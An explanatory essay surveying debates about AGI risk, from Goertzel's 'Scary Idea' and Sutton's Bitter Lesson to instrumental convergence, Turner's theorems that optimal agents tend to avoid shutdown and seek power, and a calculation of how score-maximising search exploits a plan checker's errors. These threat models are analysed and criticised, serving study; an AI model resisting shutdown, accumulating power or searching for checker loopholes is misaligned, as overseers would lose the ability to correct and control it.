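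By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel said he could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he reconstructed one from conversations and online writing. It had four premises, and he gave a view on each:

- **A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.** Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He was not convinced, because nobody fully understands how intelligence and empathy are related.
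- **Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little or no respect for them.** Goertzel doubted this. Human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms, and he thought them fairly robust.
- **A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.** In a hard takeoff, an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent, and people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.
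- **A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly AGI.** Goertzel had no strong view about the probability. He thought it depended on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

The premise about random minds matters less than it may seem, because nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. Developers train language models on human writing and then adjust them towards behaviour that people want, so it is more useful to ask what kinds of mind this process produces.

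Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense given its premises, and he agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He mainly objected that the Institute's supporters had shown a catastrophe to be possible and then spoken as if they had shown it to be likely. Suppose someone gives a hard takeoff a 60% chance and thinks that 60% of hard takeoffs would end in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so even someone who thinks each step more likely than not should not call the outcome highly likely. But few people would go ahead with a project that had a 36% chance of killing everyone. Goertzel therefore needed the risk to be small as well as unproven, and he gave no estimate of it.

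He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A mathematical proof is about an abstract machine, and it applies to a real computer only under assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. The proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into one. Goertzel thought an AGI would learn human values better by dealing with people, although that process comes with no guarantees. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

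These doubts look sound, since no developer has proved anything of the kind about a leading model. But they do not count against the Scary Idea itself, because if provable safety is unattainable and AGI without it is deadly, nobody should build AGI.

Goertzel's own plan had four steps:

1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers.
2. Study them empirically, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
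3. Use the data, together with conceptual work, to try to reach a solid theory of AGI's intelligence and ethics.
4. Decide collectively what to do next. People might build a superhuman AI, pause development because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

The plan needs a period in which AGI systems are advanced enough to be informative but too weak to cause a catastrophe, so it depends heavily on Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress. So far, progress has been gradual enough for developers to release a long series of models and for researchers to study them. Developers call this practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from the problems "iterative deployment". The later steps of the plan have gone less well, and in 2026 Pachocki still saw no satisfactory theory of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

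The collective decision was always the weakest step, because Goertzel listed a pause among the options but wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought people would die because of a delay, since advanced AGI could help cure diseases that were killing people every day.

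### The Bitter Lesson

Goertzel wanted to design an AGI and then learn from it. Many of today's builders trust design much less, and they often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton's first case was chess, where most researchers were trying to build in human understanding of the game before a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The winning program relied on massive, deep search. Many of the researchers were dismayed and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition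 in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early computer-vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but deep learning has since replaced those methods.

Sutton found the same sequence in every case. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He thought researchers kept making this mistake because they assumed the available computing power would stay constant. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, so a method that can use the extra power overtakes one that cannot.

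If Sutton is right, nobody needs a theory of intelligence before building an intelligent system, and building such a theory into the system may do harm, because people are poor judges of what he called "how we think we think". His argument has much more support now than it had in 2019, because developers have improved language models largely by training bigger networks on more data with more computation. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article on Sutton's essay, cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found strong adherence to the essay's principles. That study is evidence of how researchers in the field came to work, but the better evidence that the lesson is true is what the systems can do, including the mathematical proofs of November 2026.

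Brooks had spent his career building things, but a week after Sutton's essay he replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had only moved their ingenuity to a different place. The networks that did so well at labelling images were convolutional, meaning people had designed them to recognize an object wherever it appeared in the picture. Learning to do that from scratch would have taken many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the architecture and the training regime, and assembled and labelled the data. The networks failed where people had left something out. One read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Brooks wrote that no human driver would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white.

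Sutton and Brooks agree more than their titles suggest. Sutton accepted that modern vision networks use convolution and certain built-in invariances, and he advised building in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. They differed more sharply about cost. Brooks thought progress was not sustainable if only very large companies could pay for the training. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) confirm part of this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reporting that the computation needed for training has been doubling every few months and that even top universities have a fraction of what companies use. But companies have paid for this training, and progress has continued.

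Sutton's lesson also poses a problem for the engineering-first side. He described the contents of minds as "irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that holds for trained networks too, Goertzel's third step may fail, leaving builders with very capable systems but no compact theory of how they behave. That may not slow the building much, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the systems are safe.

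### Rahimi, LeCun and the charge of alchemy

Researchers had already quarrelled about this lack of theory. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht received the test-of-time award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited the alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but added that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He did not want healthcare and public debate to depend on systems built in the same spirit.

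LeCun answered the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. Understanding was a good thing, he wrote, but so was inventing new methods, and in the history of technology the invention had almost always come before the theory. He gave five examples:

- the telescope came before optics
- the steam engine came before thermodynamics
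- the aeroplane came before aerodynamics
- radio and data communication came before information theory
- the computer came before computer science

LeCun's explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complex ones only when they matter in practice. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had done damage before. Researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution, even though the networks often worked well. They turned to methods with better proofs, and LeCun compared them to someone who loses their car keys in the dark and looks for them under the street light.

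In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers see why a method worked. LeCun liked the idea but warned that there might be no simple theorems about neural networks, just as physicists have no general formula for how three bodies move under each other's gravity.

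In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Recht and Rahimi explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They complained that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked, and they wanted controlled experiments like those in physics. They also corrected an example from the talk, in which a small change to a program's rounding had ruined a training run. A colleague had traced the failure to a bug in Adam, a popular training algorithm. The rounding change had turned the setting that controls how slowly Adam forgets past steps from 0.999 into 1, so new steps had no weight and the algorithm divided by zero. This was the sort of explanation Recht and Rahimi wanted. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi later suggested finding more such explanations by removing parts of a system one at a time and running basic sanity tests.

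The quarrel was largely between two kinds of engineer, since neither man wanted to stop building until a theory was ready. Rahimi's request would make Goertzel's second and third steps easier.

### Did the inventions come before the theories?

LeCun's history is about half right. His best example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen had one working in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how efficient such an engine could be, in 1824. But Newcomen's engine condensed steam so that atmospheric pressure pushed a piston down, and natural philosophers had been studying that pressure since the 1640s. The telescope appeared in 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses worked in 1611, drawing on centuries of earlier work on light.

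Radio and the computer are weaker examples of invention preceding theory. James Clerk Maxwell's theory implied the existence of radio waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi began sending messages with them in the 1890s. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in a mathematical paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. LeCun can put these inventions before theory only by choosing theories that came later, information theory for radio and computer science as a whole for the computer.

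The aeroplane may be the most instructive example. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, years before physicists had a good theory of wings. They relied on the kind of controlled experiment that Recht and Rahimi were asking for, rather than on trial and error. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 small wing shapes, because they had found the published figures unreliable.

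LeCun's account of neural networks is also incomplete. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that the field neglected neural networks for decades for poor reasons, but they also cite the argument that the revival in the 2010s happened largely because chips suited to parallel computation had become available. If so, a friendlier attitude among theorists would not have been enough.

Others have objected that the inventors LeCun cites understood more than he acknowledged. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI researcher quoted in VentureBeat, says their kind of engineering was built on natural science, whereas deep learning began from a metaphor about neurons. Robert Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and claims that engineers have always had a theory of their devices that at least predicts the output from the input. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it very rarely leaves its rails,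 so its designers need not test it on streets and beaches.

Worden argues that testing a machine is informative only if we have a theory of how the machine works. He imagines a multiplying machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. He thinks a neural network is in the same position, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of weights.

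Tests can show how reliable a machine is likely to be, even without a theory of how it works. If it passes 120 test cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 2.5% of the cases it will meet. But showing in the same way that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The sample must also resemble later use, which is hard to ensure when circumstances change or when someone is looking for inputs that cause a failure.

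Cryptographers face that second problem all the time. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's answer to LeCun, compares cryptography to alchemy as it was practiced before Claude Shannon's work and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key encryption in 1976. People had designed ciphers for centuries without much theory, and their ciphers seemed strong until somebody broke them. A cipher can work perfectly in everyday use and still be useless against an attacker. LeCun's examples are much better evidence that people can build a machine without a theory than that they can tell without one whether it is safe. Steam boilers kept exploding for much of the nineteenth century while engineers learned to make them safe.

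### Whether AGI has a specification

Some critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in a 2024 paper, accept the engineers' standards and argue that AGI fails to meet them. Engineers who test a product normally know what it is for and in what conditions people will use it. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' account of the argument, it is hard to test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as a universal algorithm for acting in any environment. Most of Gebru and Torres's paper is a history connecting the goal of AGI with the eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not rely on that history. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary says that Gebru and Torres urge researchers to concentrate on well-defined and scoped systems.

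Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the objection from testing to research goals, arguing that the word AGI gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 suggested that its agreement with Microsoft instead set the threshold at systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a product that does a few things extremely well. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) also notes that AI researchers dispute what AGI means and whether the term is coherent.

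"General" is no clearer than "intelligence". It may mean that a system already performs many tasks, that developers could train it for any task, or that it can handle data it has never seen. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it "generality debt" when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it has to do. They adapted the term from "technical debt", which is what programmers call a shortcut that makes more work later. Like Recht and Rahimi, they also complain that researchers blur science and engineering. A typical paper reports a high score on a benchmark without stating which hypothesis it tested or what result would have counted against it. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

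The obvious reply is to define AGI better. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics. To make the definition measurable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of data on human ability tests. They weighted each ability at 10% and adapted tests designed for people. A machine that passes everything scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

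| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
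| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores are from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. But the scores still show that researchers can measure progress towards a stated target and find specific weaknesses for engineers to work on. For example, neither model could store new information from its experience over the long term.

The total is harder to interpret. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system could score 90% without being able to form lasting memories, although an employee with that disability would struggle in most jobs. The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so an AI that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher. This follows from the definition's purpose, which is to capture the breadth of an educated adult. It deliberately leaves out physical skills, specialized professional knowledge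 and economic value, so a machine could pass this test and fail OpenAI's, or the reverse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They conceded that a careful definition might avoid some of the problems, but thought that any single goal for the whole field would crowd out others and that the term "AGI" had already attracted too much hype. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer to the narrower charge that nobody can say what an AGI is, because their target is specific enough for researchers to pursue it and tell whether they have fallen short.

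They do much less to answer Gebru and Torres. An engineer's specification also covers what a product must not do and the conditions under which those limits must hold. Developers write such requirements for particular models, but the definition of AGI contains none. Its tests measure only what a machine can do, so a machine could score 100% and still deceive its users.

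## The case for reasoning about AGI's dangers before it exists

Some researchers think people need to know whether an AGI would be dangerous before they have one to test. Nobody knows yet how one will work, so these researchers mostly rely on black-box arguments about its goals and abilities. Engineers usually predict what a machine will do from how it works, so they can reasonably question whether anyone can predict an AGI's behavior soundly without knowing that.

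### Predicting the winner without the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to foresee either man's moves. In any position he could only guess the move that looked best to him, and he would make the same guess for both players. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can predict that the game will probably end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against that belief.

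The Elo rating system quantifies such predictions. A win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). For a 400-point lead, this is 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76. The formula doesn't include openings, tactics or how either player thinks, and people also use it to rate chess programs.

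Elo ratings come from recorded games. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points and the opponent loses them. Under one common version of the rule, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a loss, so a rating that is too high soon falls. An Elo forecast therefore uses a lot of data about past games but none about how the players think. It shows that people can predict what a capable agent will achieve without understanding the agent, but nobody has a comparable record for AGI, and the world is not a game with fixed rules.

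Yudkowsky's other example depends less on a track record. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city. Astronomers can predict the positions of the planets by calculating forward step by step from where they are now, whereas Yudkowsky can predict the destination without knowing the route or the starting point.

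A passenger who predicts that his friend will get him to the airport on time must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough, and knows the city well enough. Anyone making a similar prediction about an AGI must assume that it has a goal, that people know the goal, and that it is competent in the real world. We know the goal in chess from the rules, and the driver's goal from the friendship, but critics of black-box arguments often doubt that an AGI would have a stable goal at all.

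The driver's reliability also explains why a capable machine with the wrong goal would be hard to stop. A pinball almost always ends up in the hole at the bottom of the table, but it stops if someone blocks the hole. A driver who meets a closed road takes another. If an AGI pursued a goal in that way, it might look for a way around any safeguard that blocked it.

The machine-learning paper *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses the airport example to suggest that an objective is often simpler to describe than the behaviour that achieves it. When a system learns what its user wants, mistakes may therefore be easier to find by examining the reward function it has learned than by examining its behaviour. Researchers could then measure the system's goal instead of assuming it, at least for systems that learn a separate reward function.

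### Instrumental convergence

If people don't know an AGI's goal, they cannot predict the outcome of its actions the way Yudkowsky predicts the outcome of Kasparov's. The idea of instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict some of its behaviour anyway. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win while it is switched off, could play better with more computing power, and would win fewer games if someone changed its goal. It therefore has reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected advanced systems to have them unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

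Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. He claimed that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot assume that a very intelligent machine will share their goals.

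Giving a machine a modest task may not remove the danger. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) gives the example of a machine that has to fill a cauldron. The machine scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and it maximizes its expected score. Once the cauldron looks full, the machine may be 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Adding more water might raise that to 99.99%, and the score includes no penalty for flooding the room. The instruction to maximize makes this seemingly limited task open-ended.

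Marvin Minsky had imagined a more extreme case, in which a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet into computers. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, including VP ≠ VNP, without doing anything of the kind. This is evidence against the careless reading that any capable system with a hard problem would seize resources, but it does not refute Minsky's point about an agent that would do anything to raise its chance of success.

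Bostrom's statement moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step is much harder than it looks, and that people who worry about catastrophe need a further step after it. He separates three claims:

- **Usefulness.** Some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
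- **Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those aims.
- **Catastrophic pursuit.** They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people commit serious crimes to gain power, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

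The claim about usefulness is hard to dispute, since being able to act helps with most goals an agent might have. The other two claims depend on what else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from human values, which a machine may lack. That is true, but they would then need evidence about the values that training produces, which instrumental convergence does not provide.

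Thorstad thinks the more alarming examples assume a machine with a crude understanding of its instructions. Russell described a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and said its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer shows the model understood the unstated limits of the task. But it is weak evidence about how a much more capable agent would act if it had the opportunity, since a machine can understand what people want without sharing their aims.

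### A theorem about staying switched on

LeCun and Zador thought fears of machines seeking power came from treating machines like people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cited the 2019 Facebook debate and tried to settle part of it with mathematics. Like Russell, they used Markov decision processes, but they considered many possible goals rather than his single goal of delivering coffee.

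For example, suppose an agent can finish in one of four end states. One is "off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If there were 99 other end states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

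Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. Their theorem does not require random rewards. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action over its alternative if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as oppose it. For example, rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" receives the 10 in 6 of these, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18.

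They also defined power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, their formula is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from then on if it acts optimally, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. If the rewards in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent is extremely patient, its power is 3/4 while it can still choose among three end states. This is because the largest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average. In the "off" state its power is 1/2.

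Turner and colleagues applied their main result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state it can never leave, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. They concluded that, for the same reason, optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down.

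The shutdown result rests on strong assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally.
- It cares only about its average reward in the very long run.
- Every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

Zador's objection that attacking people is risky doesn't apply under the assumption about long-run averages, because a one-time loss makes no difference to an average over unlimited time. The result changes if each end state instead gives a one-time reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and staying on carries a penalty of 0.25. With three other end states, staying on is then optimal only about 50% of the time, instead of 75%. With 99, it is optimal 74% of the time. Having more end states to choose from makes staying on optimal more often, but a large enough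 penalty can still outweigh this.

Thorstad argues against the assumption about shutdown with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the small case, replacing "off" with 97 such states leaves only 3 of 100 end states outside Dreamland, so staying active is optimal with probability 3%. The theorem then implies that most agents will choose to count sheep.

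Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two poor options. If they accept the prediction, engineers have an easy way to make a machine harmless. If they say a sensible agent would see that all the sheep states are much the same, they abandon the counting that led to their conclusion about shutdown. Their best answer is probably that the goals people give machines mostly concern the outside world, which a machine counting sheep cannot affect. This seems right, but it is a claim about which goals machines will have, and counting across all reward functions was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

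The word "power" can also mislead. In the theorem, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and a machine whose goal is to help people could do that too. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Even in the theorem's sense, seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move to a state from which it can reach three end states, or take another route that leads to only two of them. The first choice gives it more power (3/4 against 2/3), but is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour if the best end state is one of the two.

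Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they did not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also noted that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Their theorem shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown needs no special explanation in an optimal agent of this kind, which answers the charge that the idea comes from treating machines like people, but it does not give the probability that a real machine will resist shutdown.

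### Why the theorem does not describe trained models

No leading model is an optimal agent. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed this in a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which notes that trained agents need not come close to maximizing reward. They replaced optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision-maker towards different outcomes. The new result covers many more kinds of agent, including some that choose partly at random.

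This makes the result more general, but it also shows that little of it depends on intelligence. In the small case, an agent that picked its end state by rolling a four-sided die would also stay on three times out of four. People who fear AGI expect it to plan around obstacles and give up other things to stay on, and the die-rolling agent would do neither.

Turner later became one of the sharpest critics of this line of work. His paper *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce an agent that values its reward. If developers reward a system for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the internal processes that lead it to recognize rubbish, move towards it and put it away. The system may end up with goals related to rubbish, or with no particular goals, rather than the goal of getting reward. The reward function therefore doesn't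 reliably describe the trained system's goals.

By March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner was calling his two theorem papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He wrote that he had wasted thousands of hours proving such theorems because he thought of reward as something agents seek to maximize. More generally, he objected that researchers had counted possible systems without asking which ones training tends to produce. In practice, neural networks trained on some four-digit addition problems learn to solve new ones. The same reasoning would imply that they fail, because far more functions fit the training examples and get other problems wrong than get every problem right.

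Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would make them prefer one of the crimes, but this does not mean they were lucky to turn out kind, because upbringing and education do not shuffle values at random.

Turner limited his criticism to models that developers train mainly to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He excluded systems deliberately trained to act as independent agents. A commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on rich tasks, in which a system learns to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", although he did not think disaster would follow by default. Developers now build agents as well as chatbots, so his reassurance covers less of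 the field than it did in 2024. The theorem gives researchers a reason to test in experiments whether such agents seek power, but it does not settle the question.

### Learning to aim the rocket

Many of the gaps in these arguments come from unclear concepts. Thorstad found by analysis, without running an experiment, that people were using "power" to mean several different things. An experimenter who measured power in the theorem's sense would count a helpful machine and a dangerous one as equally worrying. Philosophy-first researchers conclude from such cases that people need to know what they are looking for before they can design a good test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) described its goal in these terms, as resolving enough basic confusions about alignment and intelligence before the technology could cause a catastrophe.

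Yudkowsky explained the approach in a dialogue of the same year, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in a world where people can build rockets but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso doubts that her work is useful. He expects engineers to point a craft at the Moon, go up and steer as necessary. Beth believes that a rocket launched this way will miss, and nobody can sketch her a path that would reach the Moon, even for a simplified rocket in empty space.

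Beth's institute instead studies how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth knows that, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannon problem, because anyone who understood how to reach the Moon would find it easy.

To orbit the Earth just above its surface, a cannonball fired horizontally would have to travel at about 7.9 kilometres a second. In one second it falls 4.9 metres, and over 7.9 kilometres the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount, so the ball never gets any closer to the ground. The calculation leaves out air, engines and fuel, but it explains what an orbit is. An engineer who understands it can add the complications one at a time.

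Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting a mathematical guarantee. She replies that no proof can make a real rocket certain to arrive, and that she wants proposals clear enough for someone else to find any mistakes. If a designer can answer every objection by saying that the rocket won't do that, the two sides can only contradict each other. Her standard resembles the engineers' demand for falsifiable claims, but she applies it to plans for a machine nobody has built.

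MIRI's essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* also uses the rocket comparison. It separates three jobs: getting a rocket safely off the ground, choosing where on the Moon to land, and working out how to get there. AI alignment corresponds to the third. As a benchmark, the essay suggests that researchers would have finished a large share of the work if they could program a hypothetical, extremely powerful computer to reliably achieve even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. This is hard partly because a machine with a camera might learn to produce images of diamonds instead, so someone has to specify the actual substance in terms that still apply after the machine revises its model of physics.

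MIRI's work is meant to improve people's understanding more generally. MIRI did not expect a particular AI to crash because it lacked one of the theories under study, just as Beth did not expect a pilot to run out of small vectors to add up. But if no specific failure would show that a theory was missing, outsiders can't easily tell whether a research project is making progress or studying the wrong problem.

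The story shows that an unrealistic calculation can clear up a practical problem, and the history of physics confirms it. But Yudkowsky chose a problem that has a short mathematical solution. Sutton, who called the contents of minds irredeemably complex, would expect no equivalent of Newton's laws for them. Newton also had data to work from, since he was explaining regularities that Johannes Kepler had found in Tycho Brahe's decades of planetary records. The history therefore supports conceptual work mainly when it draws on observations.

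*Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* summarizes a talk in which Yudkowsky gives another reason for comparing AI with rockets, which is that a rocket has to work under extreme stress. Parts that hold up in ordinary use may break under violent acceleration, and he expects a method that works on a clumsy robot to fail when the system becomes more intelligent than people. He also believes that people will get only one try at aligning such a system. The comparison gives engineers a reason to test methods under harder conditions, but it does not show which methods will fail.

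### Assuming an intelligent opponent

An ordinary engineer worries about bad luck, such as a strong wind or a worn part. A computer-security specialist must also worry about someone who searches for the worst possible combination of circumstances. Soares noted in his 2017 talk that a program may have a dozen small flaws, none serious in normal use, and that an attacker can find and combine them. Specialists therefore assume from the start that an intelligent opponent will study their system, a habit they call the security mindset.

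Soares's comparison concerned any powerful search for the highest score. Such a search may turn up strange cases that its designers never considered, because the most extreme cases often score highest. It can find a loophole without any intent to harm. Soares did not want researchers to build a hostile AGI and then try to outwit it, a contest he thought they would lose.

Suppose a program checks an AI system's plans and wrongly approves one harmful plan in every 10,000 plans it sees. A tester who tried 1,000 random plans would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. If the system then proposed a single random plan, the risk of the checker wrongly approving it would be 0.01%. Now suppose the system generates 50,000 plans and carries out the approved one with the highest score, and that harmful plans score highest because they skip costly precautions. There is a 99.3% chance that the checker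 approves at least one harmful plan, in which case the system will carry one out. The checker is as accurate as before, but searching for the highest score makes the system much more likely to act on one of its mistakes.

This calculation shows that a low error rate on random cases gives little protection against a search that favours the errors. It does not show whether an AGI would search that way. In the example, the danger disappears if the harmful plans score badly, and developers can try to make sure they do. Thinking about the worst case is also a poor way to estimate how likely it is, just as knowing that a professional burglar could pick most front-door locks is a poor way to estimate how often houses are burgled.

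Security specialists use testing as well as argument. When the US government chose a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2000, it published the candidate ciphers and invited experts around the world to break them. The organizers used conceptual reasoning to decide what kind of opponent to plan for, but they gained confidence in the winning cipher largely because skilled people had tried to break it and failed. AI developers already pay people to attack current models in much the same way. They cannot yet have anyone test an AGI like this, and they cannot be sure that an AGI searching for loopholes would miss the ones those people missed.

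## Why some researchers distrust arguments that treat AGI as a black box

Some careful critics of black-box arguments take the danger of AGI seriously. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at first found the classic arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky quite convincing but later came to doubt several of their steps. He explained why in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

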